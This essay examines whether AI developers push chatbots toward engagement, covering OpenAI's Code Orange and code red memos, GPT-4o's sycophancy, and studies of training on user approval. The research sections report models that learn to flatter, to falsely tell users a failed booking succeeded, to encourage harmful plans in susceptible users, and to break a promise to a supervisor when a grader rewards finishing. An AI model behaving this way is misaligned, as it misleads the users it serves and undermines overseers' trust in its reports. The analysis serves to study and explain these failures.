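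### Code Orange

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5's launch, that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also tracked how often people came back, which it took as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful. OpenAI had learned to distrust thumbs-up ratings, but it apparently still trusted return visits, even though HH had done well on daily return three months earlier, according to the four employees.

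In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told the Times he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

A target for daily users doesn't require flattery, because faster answers and better search could also raise the number. The memo had other goals too, which may have included safety. OpenAI was also still improving its safeguards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

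Still, if the employees' account is accurate, Turley told staff in one message that the safer model had a problem with users and that he wanted more daily users. This is much closer than anything known about HH to the 4.5% column in the example with two rankings, where the better product reduces usage. We'd need to know what staff changed in response before concluding that OpenAI gave up some safety to gain users.

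### Code red

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released a widely praised model, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. In his memo, he asked for more speed, reliability and personalization, and delayed work on advertising and several other products, Newsday reported. He also called for "better use of user signals" and, according to Tangermann in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

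The Wall Street Journal took "user signals" to include the kind of one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Tangermann goes further and writes that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even if it made the models more sycophantic. The quoted words don't establish that, because "better use" could mean giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI had promised in April. According to the Journal, Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of the method and could now get its benefits.

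The aim of topping LM Arena makes it a little harder to accept that the update was a mistake, because the leaderboard ranks models by which of two answers people prefer on the spot. Improving a model's accuracy would help its ranking, but so might making its tone more agreeable.

OpenAI's executives described the code red as routine. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called it "a way of forcing company focus" (Nolan, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*, 2025). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Both are probably right, but a routine code red can still change what a company rewards. By February, ChatGPT was growing by more than 10% a month again (Business Today, 2026). New models and features may account for that growth,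 so it isn't evidence that flattery had returned.

The same technique deserves a different judgment in December than in April, because by December OpenAI knew what user feedback could do to a model and had a test to catch it. OpenAI fixed the proxy if it used the feedback and kept sycophancy low, but knowingly chose the proxy if it released the model even though sycophancy rose along with usage. Altman's memo alone doesn't show which happened.

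### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered the warmth people had missed. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, people briefed on the decision said that officials had also given another reason in internal meetings, which was that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain.

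The 0.1% figure understates how many people would have liked to use GPT-4o, since only paying users could select it, and they had to find it in a submenu for every new chat. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that 0.1% was about 100,000 people a day. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one that called for retiring Altman instead of GPT-4o.

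If OpenAI had cared only about usage, it might have kept GPT-4o for the people who still used it. But by then retiring the model put little usage at risk, and a California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users. The retirement therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would protect a minority of users if that meant losing many others.

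### Which explanation fits which decision?

A mistaken proxy explains the training of HH well, since OpenAI misjudged how its changes would combine and its engineers corrected the reward after seeing the result. It explains the launch less well, because the company's own experts had warned it and it had an easy alternative. The launch still seems more likely to have been a misjudgement than an informed choice. That would change if a record showed that whoever approved HH had read the complaints about sycophancy and accepted the sycophancy for the sake of daily use.

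The later decisions look more like informed choices than mistakes, though not always choices to put engagement above users' interests. OpenAI knew that GG flattered people but kept it, reportedly because it was good at math, science and coding. It also knew that GPT-4o harmed some users, but restored it for others who had asked for it. The Code Orange target is the strongest sign that OpenAI chose a proxy knowingly, since it followed a complaint about the safer model's appeal. However, the evidence for the target comes from unnamed employees describing messages that OpenAI hasn't published.

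Investigators may fill some of these gaps. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on how it keeps users engaged and on ChatGPT's sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Eight states have since sued, alleging that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). The most useful records would cover the approval of HH, the reasons for going back to GG and the sycophancy scores of every candidate OpenAI considered after Code Orange.

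## What do models learn when they are trained on users' approval or engagement?

OpenAI suspected that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but its April 2025 update changed several things at once. Researchers have tested the effect of approval more directly, using simulated users, recruited participants and data from real products.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

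*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in training a small, safety-trained Llama model to earn good ratings. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

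They tried four kinds of conversation, and the model picked up a different bad habit in each:

- When users of a therapy chatbot wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, it encouraged them.
- When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, it claimed that the booking had gone through.
- When users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
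- When users asked about politics, it agreed strongly with their views, however extreme.

These habits appeared within a few rounds. Training also made Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, behave much worse.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some therapy users "gameable", meaning a chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. Even when just 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else sound advice.

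A simple calculation shows why the other 98% don't prevent this. Suppose a gameable user scores encouragement at +1 and sound advice at −1, and everyone else does the opposite. The average scores are then:

- Always give sound advice: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96
- Always encourage: 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 1 = −0.96
- Encourage only gameable users: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 = 1

The majority's ratings can't offset the minority's, because the majority never sees or rates the answers the minority receives. A model that can distinguish the two groups scores best by treating them differently.

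In the experiment, the model could easily tell gameable users from the others, because each conversation came with a description of the user's character. Another model had written these descriptions, with instructions to make gameable users seem gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. But the targeting also emerged when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. A real chatbot could find similar clues in what users write or in its memory of earlier chats. Paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer and can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters.

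### Why the safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy model remained nearly as harmful. But its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem. The tests had missed much of the harm even when the training data contained no safety examples. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered its harmful answers.

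The second safeguard was a separate language model that removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations it led the trained model to deceive users differently. Instead of falsely claiming success, the model tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at catching this. In the therapy conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned from the remaining borderline ones to give harmful advice.

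Neither safeguard changed what the simulated users rewarded, so the model could still score well by pleasing them in ways the safeguard missed. Asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering rarely helped either. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had not included written reasoning. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it could mislead a reviewer who trusted it.

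All the ratings in these experiments came from simulated users. Williams and colleagues deliberately gave these users exploitable tastes, so the 2% is an assumption, not an estimate of how many such people exist. The experiments do show that such users can affect what a model learns even when they are rare.

### Competing for sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities but no deliberately harmful tastes, who each chose between two messages written from the same source.

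One training method, "choices" in the table, taught a model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other, "choices and comments", also taught it to predict the audience's written reactions. The researchers compared each trained model with its untrained original on new material. A gain of 5 points means that the trained model won 55% of the comparisons. GPT-4o checked whether the messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

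| Task | Model | Trained on | Gain in win rate | Deceptive messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Choices | +0.1 points | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Sales | Qwen | Choices and comments | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | Choices | +6.3 points | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Sales | Llama | Choices and comments | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | Choices | +2.4 points | 5.7% → 7.0% |
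| Elections | Qwen | Choices and comments | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | Choices | +4.2 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Llama | Choices and comments | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | Choices | +5.4 points | 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | Choices and comments | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | Choices | +2.8 points | 7.8% → 6.6% |
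| Social media | Llama | Choices and comments | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception increased in ten of the twelve cases, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements rose by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points, and encouragement of unsafe behavior in the social media posts rose by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

The abstract makes the trade-off look steeper than it was in some of these cases. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two Llama models trained in different ways. The model with the 6.3-point gain had a relative rise in deception of 5.7%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The social media figures come from the same model, but the 188.6% rise in disinformation is from a low base, an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of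 posts.

It is also unclear how much the deception helped. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about half while its sales barely changed, and Llama won more attention with less disinformation. Audiences may have rewarded confident, specific claims, which led the models to invent details. For example, one pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Or retraining may have made the models less careful in general. Training a control model on randomly chosen messages would help separate these explanations.

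### What recruited participants prefer

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Participants compared pitches from the untrained model and the one trained on choices and comments, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to its 55.9% success rate with simulated shoppers. The simulation therefore predicted people's choices well, at least for this task.

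But if the classifier found nearly all the false claims, they can't explain most of that advantage. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches contained one. Even if false claims had made those pitches win every comparison instead of half, they would have added 1.3 points to the win rate. The model seems to have become more persuasive mainly in other ways.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides better evidence that people reward a specific fault. The researchers first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

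Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read an answer that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic answers relative to the critical ones, measured on seven-point scales.

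| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rating of the answer's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varied tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, varied source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

So participants preferred the answers that made them more certain and less willing to apologize. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and said they were about 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Making the answer warmer or more machine-like didn't change its effect on their judgment. People rated an answer lower if they thought an AI had written it, but the answer influenced them just as much.

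The live chats are the most realistic of the three experiments, but nobody had established who was at fault in those conflicts. Some participants may have deserved support, and criticizing them would have been worse advice. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had already judged the person to be wrong, so it is clearer that people rated worse advice more highly. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral answer, because readers tended to take neutrality as approval. The effects could therefore come partly from criticism lowering people's confidence, not just from flattery raising it. The experiments also measured only what people intended to do after a single exchange, so we don't know how many later apologized or returned to the chatbot.

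### What users of a real chatbot approve of

Anthropic has compared harmful-looking conversations with its users' ratings of them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves users with false beliefs, replaces their moral judgment with the chatbot's, or leads them to hand over personal decisions. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' belief that a conspiracy was following them. In others, it wrote every message a user sent in a courtship.

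Such cases are rare. Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. But a moderate or severe risk of some kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held across topics, so the difference isn't just due to people rating relationship advice more generously than help with code.

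Ratings also differed according to whether users noticed the harm. Conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief were still rated above average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, which often included regret. Some of these users, for instance, had sent messages Claude wrote and then felt the words weren't their own. A thumbs-down can therefore warn a developer about harm that users recognize, but users who don't realize they were misled may give a thumbs-up.

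This evidence comes from a deployed product, but it is only a correlation. We don't know how the same people would have rated a franker answer. People who come for reassurance may give high ratings whatever they hear. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so we can't trace it to a particular reply. And people who rate their chats may differ from other users.

### Did Anthropic's preference model share the bias?

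A developer can train a chatbot with a preference model, another name for a reward model, instead of directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers and generated 32 replies to each. They then used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets, a method called best-of-N sampling.

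Stronger selection by the preference model hardly changed the rate of disempowering replies, which suggests that the model neither shared the bias in users' ratings nor corrected it. This is somewhat reassuring, since a broader training goal seems to have kept the model from rewarding these replies as much as raw ratings might. But the model didn't discourage them either, so a chatbot that already gave such replies would presumably continue to. The test conversations were artificial and unlike ordinary use, and the model that classified the replies sometimes labeled apparently equivalent ones differently, which could hide a modest effect.

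### Heavy use and dependence

Besides approval, developers can measure how much users chat. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) examined factors associated with heavy use. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran automated classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users, and conducted a 28-day trial with 981 recruited participants. In both the product data and the trial, very heavy users showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less contact with other people.

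The randomized trial doesn't establish that this link is causal. The researchers randomly assigned the version of ChatGPT and the instructions for using it, but participants still had a large say in how long they chatted, and lonely people may chat more.

An invented example shows how strong a misleading correlation can be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have just moved to a new city. Of these, 30% become heavy users and 40% rarely see friends. Among the other 800, both figures are 5%. Suppose also that chatting has no effect on anyone's friendships, and that within each group heavy users see friends as often as light users do.

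| | People | Rarely see friends | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 60 + 40 = 100 | 24 + 2 = 26 | 26% |
| Light users | 140 + 760 = 900 | 56 + 38 = 94 | 10% |

Heavy users are two and a half times as likely as others to rarely see friends, entirely because of who became a heavy user. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as loneliness at the start.

Phang and colleagues also found that voice chats were associated with better well-being after accounting for how long people used ChatGPT. That comparison has a similar weakness, because using voice may affect how long someone chats. To learn whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, as Allcott and colleagues did when they paid people to leave Facebook.

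Heavy users matter for training even if chatting does them no harm. Phang and colleagues found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. If a developer trains on whether users continue a chat, and doesn't limit how many examples each person contributes, the people who chat most will influence the model most. Their use may also be the least reliable sign that the product is good for them.

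### How much does the choice of grader matter?

During training, an automated grader chosen by the developer scores the model's answers. The grader could be a reward model that predicts thumbs-up or a program that checks whether code works. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to follow what they believe the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. They used an automated code checker as the grader, so they didn't test engagement or user approval.

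Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and articles, about trivial matters of coding style. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. If each copy then writes in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over users'.

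They applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader over users more strongly than earlier ones. The tendency was also much stronger in a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research. On one question of style, the difference between the two copies grew from 29 to 83 percentage points in the grader's favor.

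Another test of honesty set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, not users. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
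| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any of the documents, so most of the change came from teaching it that the grader rewards honesty. The choice of grader can improve the behavior of a model like this as much as it can worsen it. But such a model may be honest only where it expects a grader to check.

If the grader predicted users' approval instead, a model with the same tendency might flatter people wherever it expected flattery to score well. This is a guess, because Højmark and colleagues studied short coding tasks and a single training run. They also had to adjust their method extensively before it gave reliable results.

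### Approval as a biased label

Some errors in users' ratings are random, as when a tired user presses the wrong button, and these average out as a developer collects more ratings. Biases remain because they push many ratings in the same direction.

Suppose people would, on reflection, value a frank answer 0.5 points more than a flattering one, but flattery adds 0.8 points to their reaction in the moment. The flattering answer then leads by 0.3 points, and under the Bradley-Terry model it wins about 57% of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the frank answer has about a 5% chance of winning a majority by luck. With 10,000, it has almost none. More data therefore makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong ranking, even if every user answers honestly and the engineers fit the model correctly.

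Approval is less likely to be biased in this way when users can check an answer before they rate it, as they often can by running code. The risk is greater when they can't check, as with the hidden booking error, or when they badly want a particular answer, as in a quarrel. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise argue that training on preferences works well when people can judge success immediately, but is incomplete for advice about relationships and hard decisions. Later outcomes, such as regret or progress towards a goal, would be better labels, but they arrive weeks afterwards, few users report them, and it is hard to tell which of many answers was responsible. A developer may therefore train on approval in good faith because there isn't enough better data.

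No public experiment with real customers has followed the whole process from biased ratings through training to measured harm. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on their participants' ratings, and Williams and colleagues trained models only with simulated users. The GPT-4o update and Meta's AI characters come closer, but neither OpenAI nor Meta has published a test that links the training to harm.

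Still, the separate results fit together well enough to explain how a developer could produce a harmful model without intending to. So a chatbot's flattery of its users is, on its own, weak evidence that its developer knowingly put engagement first. The evidence is stronger if the developer has compared ratings with harm, as Anthropic did, found that they conflict, and keeps training on raw approval anyway.

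## Which ways of making money push AI developers toward engagement?

When a developer learns that its users' approval conflicts with their interests, correcting the reward may cost it money. How much depends on whether it sells subscriptions, advertising or metered access, since an extra hour of conversation is worth a different amount under each. That hour also costs the developer money, because a language model uses computing power for every word it writes.

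### What one more hour is worth

Suppose someone chats for 30 hours a month and each hour costs the developer 10 cents in computing, or $3 in all. If the user pays a flat fee, that $3 reduces the developer's profit. If the user pays no fee and sees advertising worth 15 cents an hour, the 30 hours bring in $4.50, and the developer gains $1.50 after computing costs. The table adds two other arrangements, and all its figures are invented.

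| Way of charging | Income from one more hour | Computing cost | Gain per hour | Gain over 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | 0 cents | 10 cents | −10 cents | −$3.00 |
| Advertising | 15 cents | 10 cents | +5 cents | +$1.50 |
| Metered business use | 25 cents | 10 cents | +15 cents | +$4.50 |
| Companion app with ads and a small model | 5 cents | 2 cents | +3 cents | +$0.90 |

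Metered use gives developers less reason to prolong a session than these numbers imply, even though it ranks highest on them. A business on a metered plan pays for all the text a model reads and writes, including wasted paragraphs. If one model fixes a bug for 40 cents and a wordier one makes the same fix for 60, the customer has a reason to switch. Someone using a free chatbot with ads doesn't pay for the extra text.

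A developer that charges by usage can still take on another firm's incentive to increase engagement. If it sells a companion app such as Replika metered access to its model, it earns more whenever the app's users talk for longer.

### Why a flat fee still rewards habit

Subscribers who rarely use a product tend to cancel, so a subscription business has a reason to encourage use even though the first row might suggest otherwise. Suppose a subscriber who pays $20 a month and chats for 10 hours costs $1 in computing and has a 10% chance of leaving each month, while one who chats for 30 hours costs $3 and has a 6% chance.

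- 10 hours: ($20 − $1) / 0.10 = $190 over the subscriber's lifetime
- 30 hours: ($20 − $3) / 0.06 = $283

The extra 20 hours of use cost the company $2 a month but still raise the subscriber's lifetime value by almost half, if the habit is what keeps the person subscribed. The extra use would be profitable as long as it brought the monthly chance of leaving below about 8.9%. The ideal customer opens the app every day for a short time. With 10 hours of use a month and a 6% monthly chance of leaving, that customer is worth $317.

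A flat fee weakens the incentive to lengthen conversations, but developers still have an incentive to bring people back. They can do that by making a good product. The incentive becomes a problem when making users dependent costs less.

Investors may value user growth for reasons that have little to do with current profit margins. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (August 2026) described OpenAI as under pressure to justify an $852 billion valuation before an expected stock listing. ChatGPT had just over a billion weekly users at the time. Another 5% would be about 50 million people, and if each used the invented figure of 30 hours a month, their computing would cost $1.8 billion a year. If that growth persuaded investors to value the company 1% more highly, its owners would gain $8.5 billion.

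That comparison is crude, since investors also look at revenue and cash burn. But it explains how a firm could rationally want users it loses money on, and why executives can care more about a target for daily users, like the one in OpenAI's Code Orange memo, than about the cost of an hour of use.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads. Two days earlier, according to Fortune (2026), Google had insisted it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. Microsoft's Copilot already carried ads. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's test began on 9 February with US adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, and that advertisers paid $60 per thousand views. That is 6 cents a view, so earning the 15 cents an hour in the table would have required two or three ads an hour.

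The business then grew quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Annualized ad revenue | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Over $100 million | United States |
| 31 August | $1 billion | More than 40 countries |
| 21 October | No figure given | 89 countries, over 100,000 advertisers so far |
| November, before the holiday sales | $2 billion | |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | |

The August figures come from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) and the October ones from its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The last two are from remarks by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualized figure scales recent sales up to a full year, and the days around Cyber Monday are among the least typical for retailers, so the $2 billion is the safer guide.

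Advertising revenue of $2 billion a year is about 14 cents a month for each of the 1.2 billion people who used ChatGPT each week in October. At the invented cost of 10 cents an hour, that would pay for less than an hour and a half of chat a month. The average is too low for people who see ads, because it includes subscribers on the more expensive plans and people in countries without ads. Even so, advertising probably doesn't yet make a typical extra hour profitable, though it reduces the loss on free users.

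OpenAI is also behind its plan. In April it expected $2.5 billion from ads this year, according to The Daily Upside. If annualized revenue never exceeded $1 billion before September or $3 billion after it, the year's total can't be much above $1.5 billion. Missing a target gives a company more reason to look for extra places to put ads and to want people to see them.

A developer that sells ads may value some hours of use more than others. The ads ChatGPT shows depend on the conversation, and OpenAI lets advertisers pay by the view or by the click. By August most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* reports that an executive said 20% of users show "commercial intent". Ten minutes of comparing washing machines may therefore earn more than an evening of talk about a divorce. OpenAI doesn't allow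 ads near conversations about mental health, and its advertising policies list grief, loneliness and relationship distress as sensitive. If it applies those rules well, the conversations most likely to foster dependence bring in no ad revenue directly.

A habit of confiding in ChatGPT may bring in ad revenue indirectly, even though the personal conversations themselves do not. Someone who confides in it every night will probably also ask it about washing machines, and where users allow it, the ad system also uses data from their other ChatGPT activity.

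### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states as principles that ads don't influence answers, that advertisers don't see conversations, and that there will always be a way to avoid ads. It also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and that the company puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

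OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's answers has some technical backing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that searches for ads and picks candidates, and another that writes the reply. This separation makes an answer less likely to recommend a sponsor's product. It does little about engagement, because an answer can keep someone talking without mentioning any product.

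OpenAI's promise not to pursue time spent as a goal is weaker than it sounds. Each minute of use costs OpenAI money, so giving up that goal loses it little and may even save money. The promise also doesn't cover return visits, which help OpenAI earn money from both subscriptions and advertising. OpenAI reported in March that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but it didn't publish those measures, so outsiders can't compare them with usage.

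Anthropic, by contrast, said in *Claude is a space to think*, published in early February, that Claude would stay free of ads. Its concern went beyond biased recommendations. It argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to optimize for how long people use Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It expects such incentives to spread over time as companies build ads into their revenue targets.

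This is a good account of the mechanism, and it includes return visits, which OpenAI's promise leaves out. But the post was also marketing, and Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* recounts that it came out alongside Super Bowl commercials with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gave up less by refusing ads than a company with a billion mostly free users would have. It also overstates its case when it writes that Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer. Subscriptions reward renewal, as the $190 and $283 subscribers show, and metered customers pay more for longer output. Anthropic also left itself free to revisit the decision, promising to explain why if it ever had to.

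Both companies have also written rules for how their models should treat people who rely on them. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says that Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Reliance is fine if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it and also help them find other sources of support. The test of what a person would endorse on reflection resembles the reflective self in Kleinberg's model, and it has the same difficulty, since Claude has to guess the answer.

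In October 2025, OpenAI revised the rules in its Model Spec to say more explicitly that models should respect users' real-world relationships. It also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI defines such reliance as signs of an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports the company's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that was over 1.2 million people.

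A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the document around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage criticizing a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". In the passage's example, a user might later regret an angry email, and the model should raise that possibility but leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz, a blogger who compared the two versions line by line, considers the new Spec similar to the old one in practice.

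Neither OpenAI's Spec nor Anthropic's constitution shows what the developer rewards. OpenAI said in October that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is still exploring ways to train for it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). The Spec already had a rule against flattering users in April 2025, but OpenAI released HH anyway. Anthropic says its constitution guides training, which is a closer link, but the Anthropic preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested didn't discourage disempowering replies. A written rule does make it harder for a company to claim later that it hadn't thought of the problem.

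### Companion apps and Character.AI

Engagement is a more reasonable measure of value for a companion app than for a coding assistant, where a long conversation may mean that something has gone wrong. People use a companion app for the conversation itself, much as they read a novel or play a game for its own sake. But they may also keep talking because they are lonely. An app that helped a lonely person make friends might lose a subscriber, so its developer may earn more if the app takes the place of friends.

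Character.AI was the best-known company of this kind. Its users chatted with invented or famous characters. It sold subscriptions for about $10 a month and later ran ads. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, when it had a large, devoted audience but very little revenue.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to hook children. A judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, and other families sued. Character.AI said in October 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. In January 2026, it and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. Because the cases settled, no jury decided whether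 the design had caused the deaths.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of its old valuation, subject to court approval. When it announced the sale, the company said that the service would continue and that user data would go with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported.

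Investors rewarded Character.AI for its users in 2023, and the legal bills came a year and a half later. Executives who look only a year or two ahead could know about such a risk and still take it. The case doesn't prove that engagement is unprofitable, however. The lawsuits surely hurt, and the ban on teenagers' chats must have driven away some of the company's most frequent users. But Character.AI had also lost its founders to Google and had to compete with much larger firms, and the public record doesn't separate the effects of these events.

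### Winning public votes

Developers also compete for places on leaderboards, which customers, journalists and investors use as a guide to quality. On LM Arena, visitors vote between two anonymous answers, and the Bradley-Terry model converts their votes into scores. A developer therefore needs immediate approval from voters to rank highly, even if it sells nothing to them.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on LM Arena's leaderboard. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and that wrote long, chirpy answers full of emojis. Developers could not download that version. LM Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their policy. When they added the released model, it ranked around 32nd.

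Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, and the company denied training on test questions. Still, somebody there knew that the model that won votes was different from the one Meta was shipping. Submitting a different model makes sense as publicity but would be a strange way to measure quality, and it is the clearest example of a developer choosing a proxy because of how the results look to outsiders.

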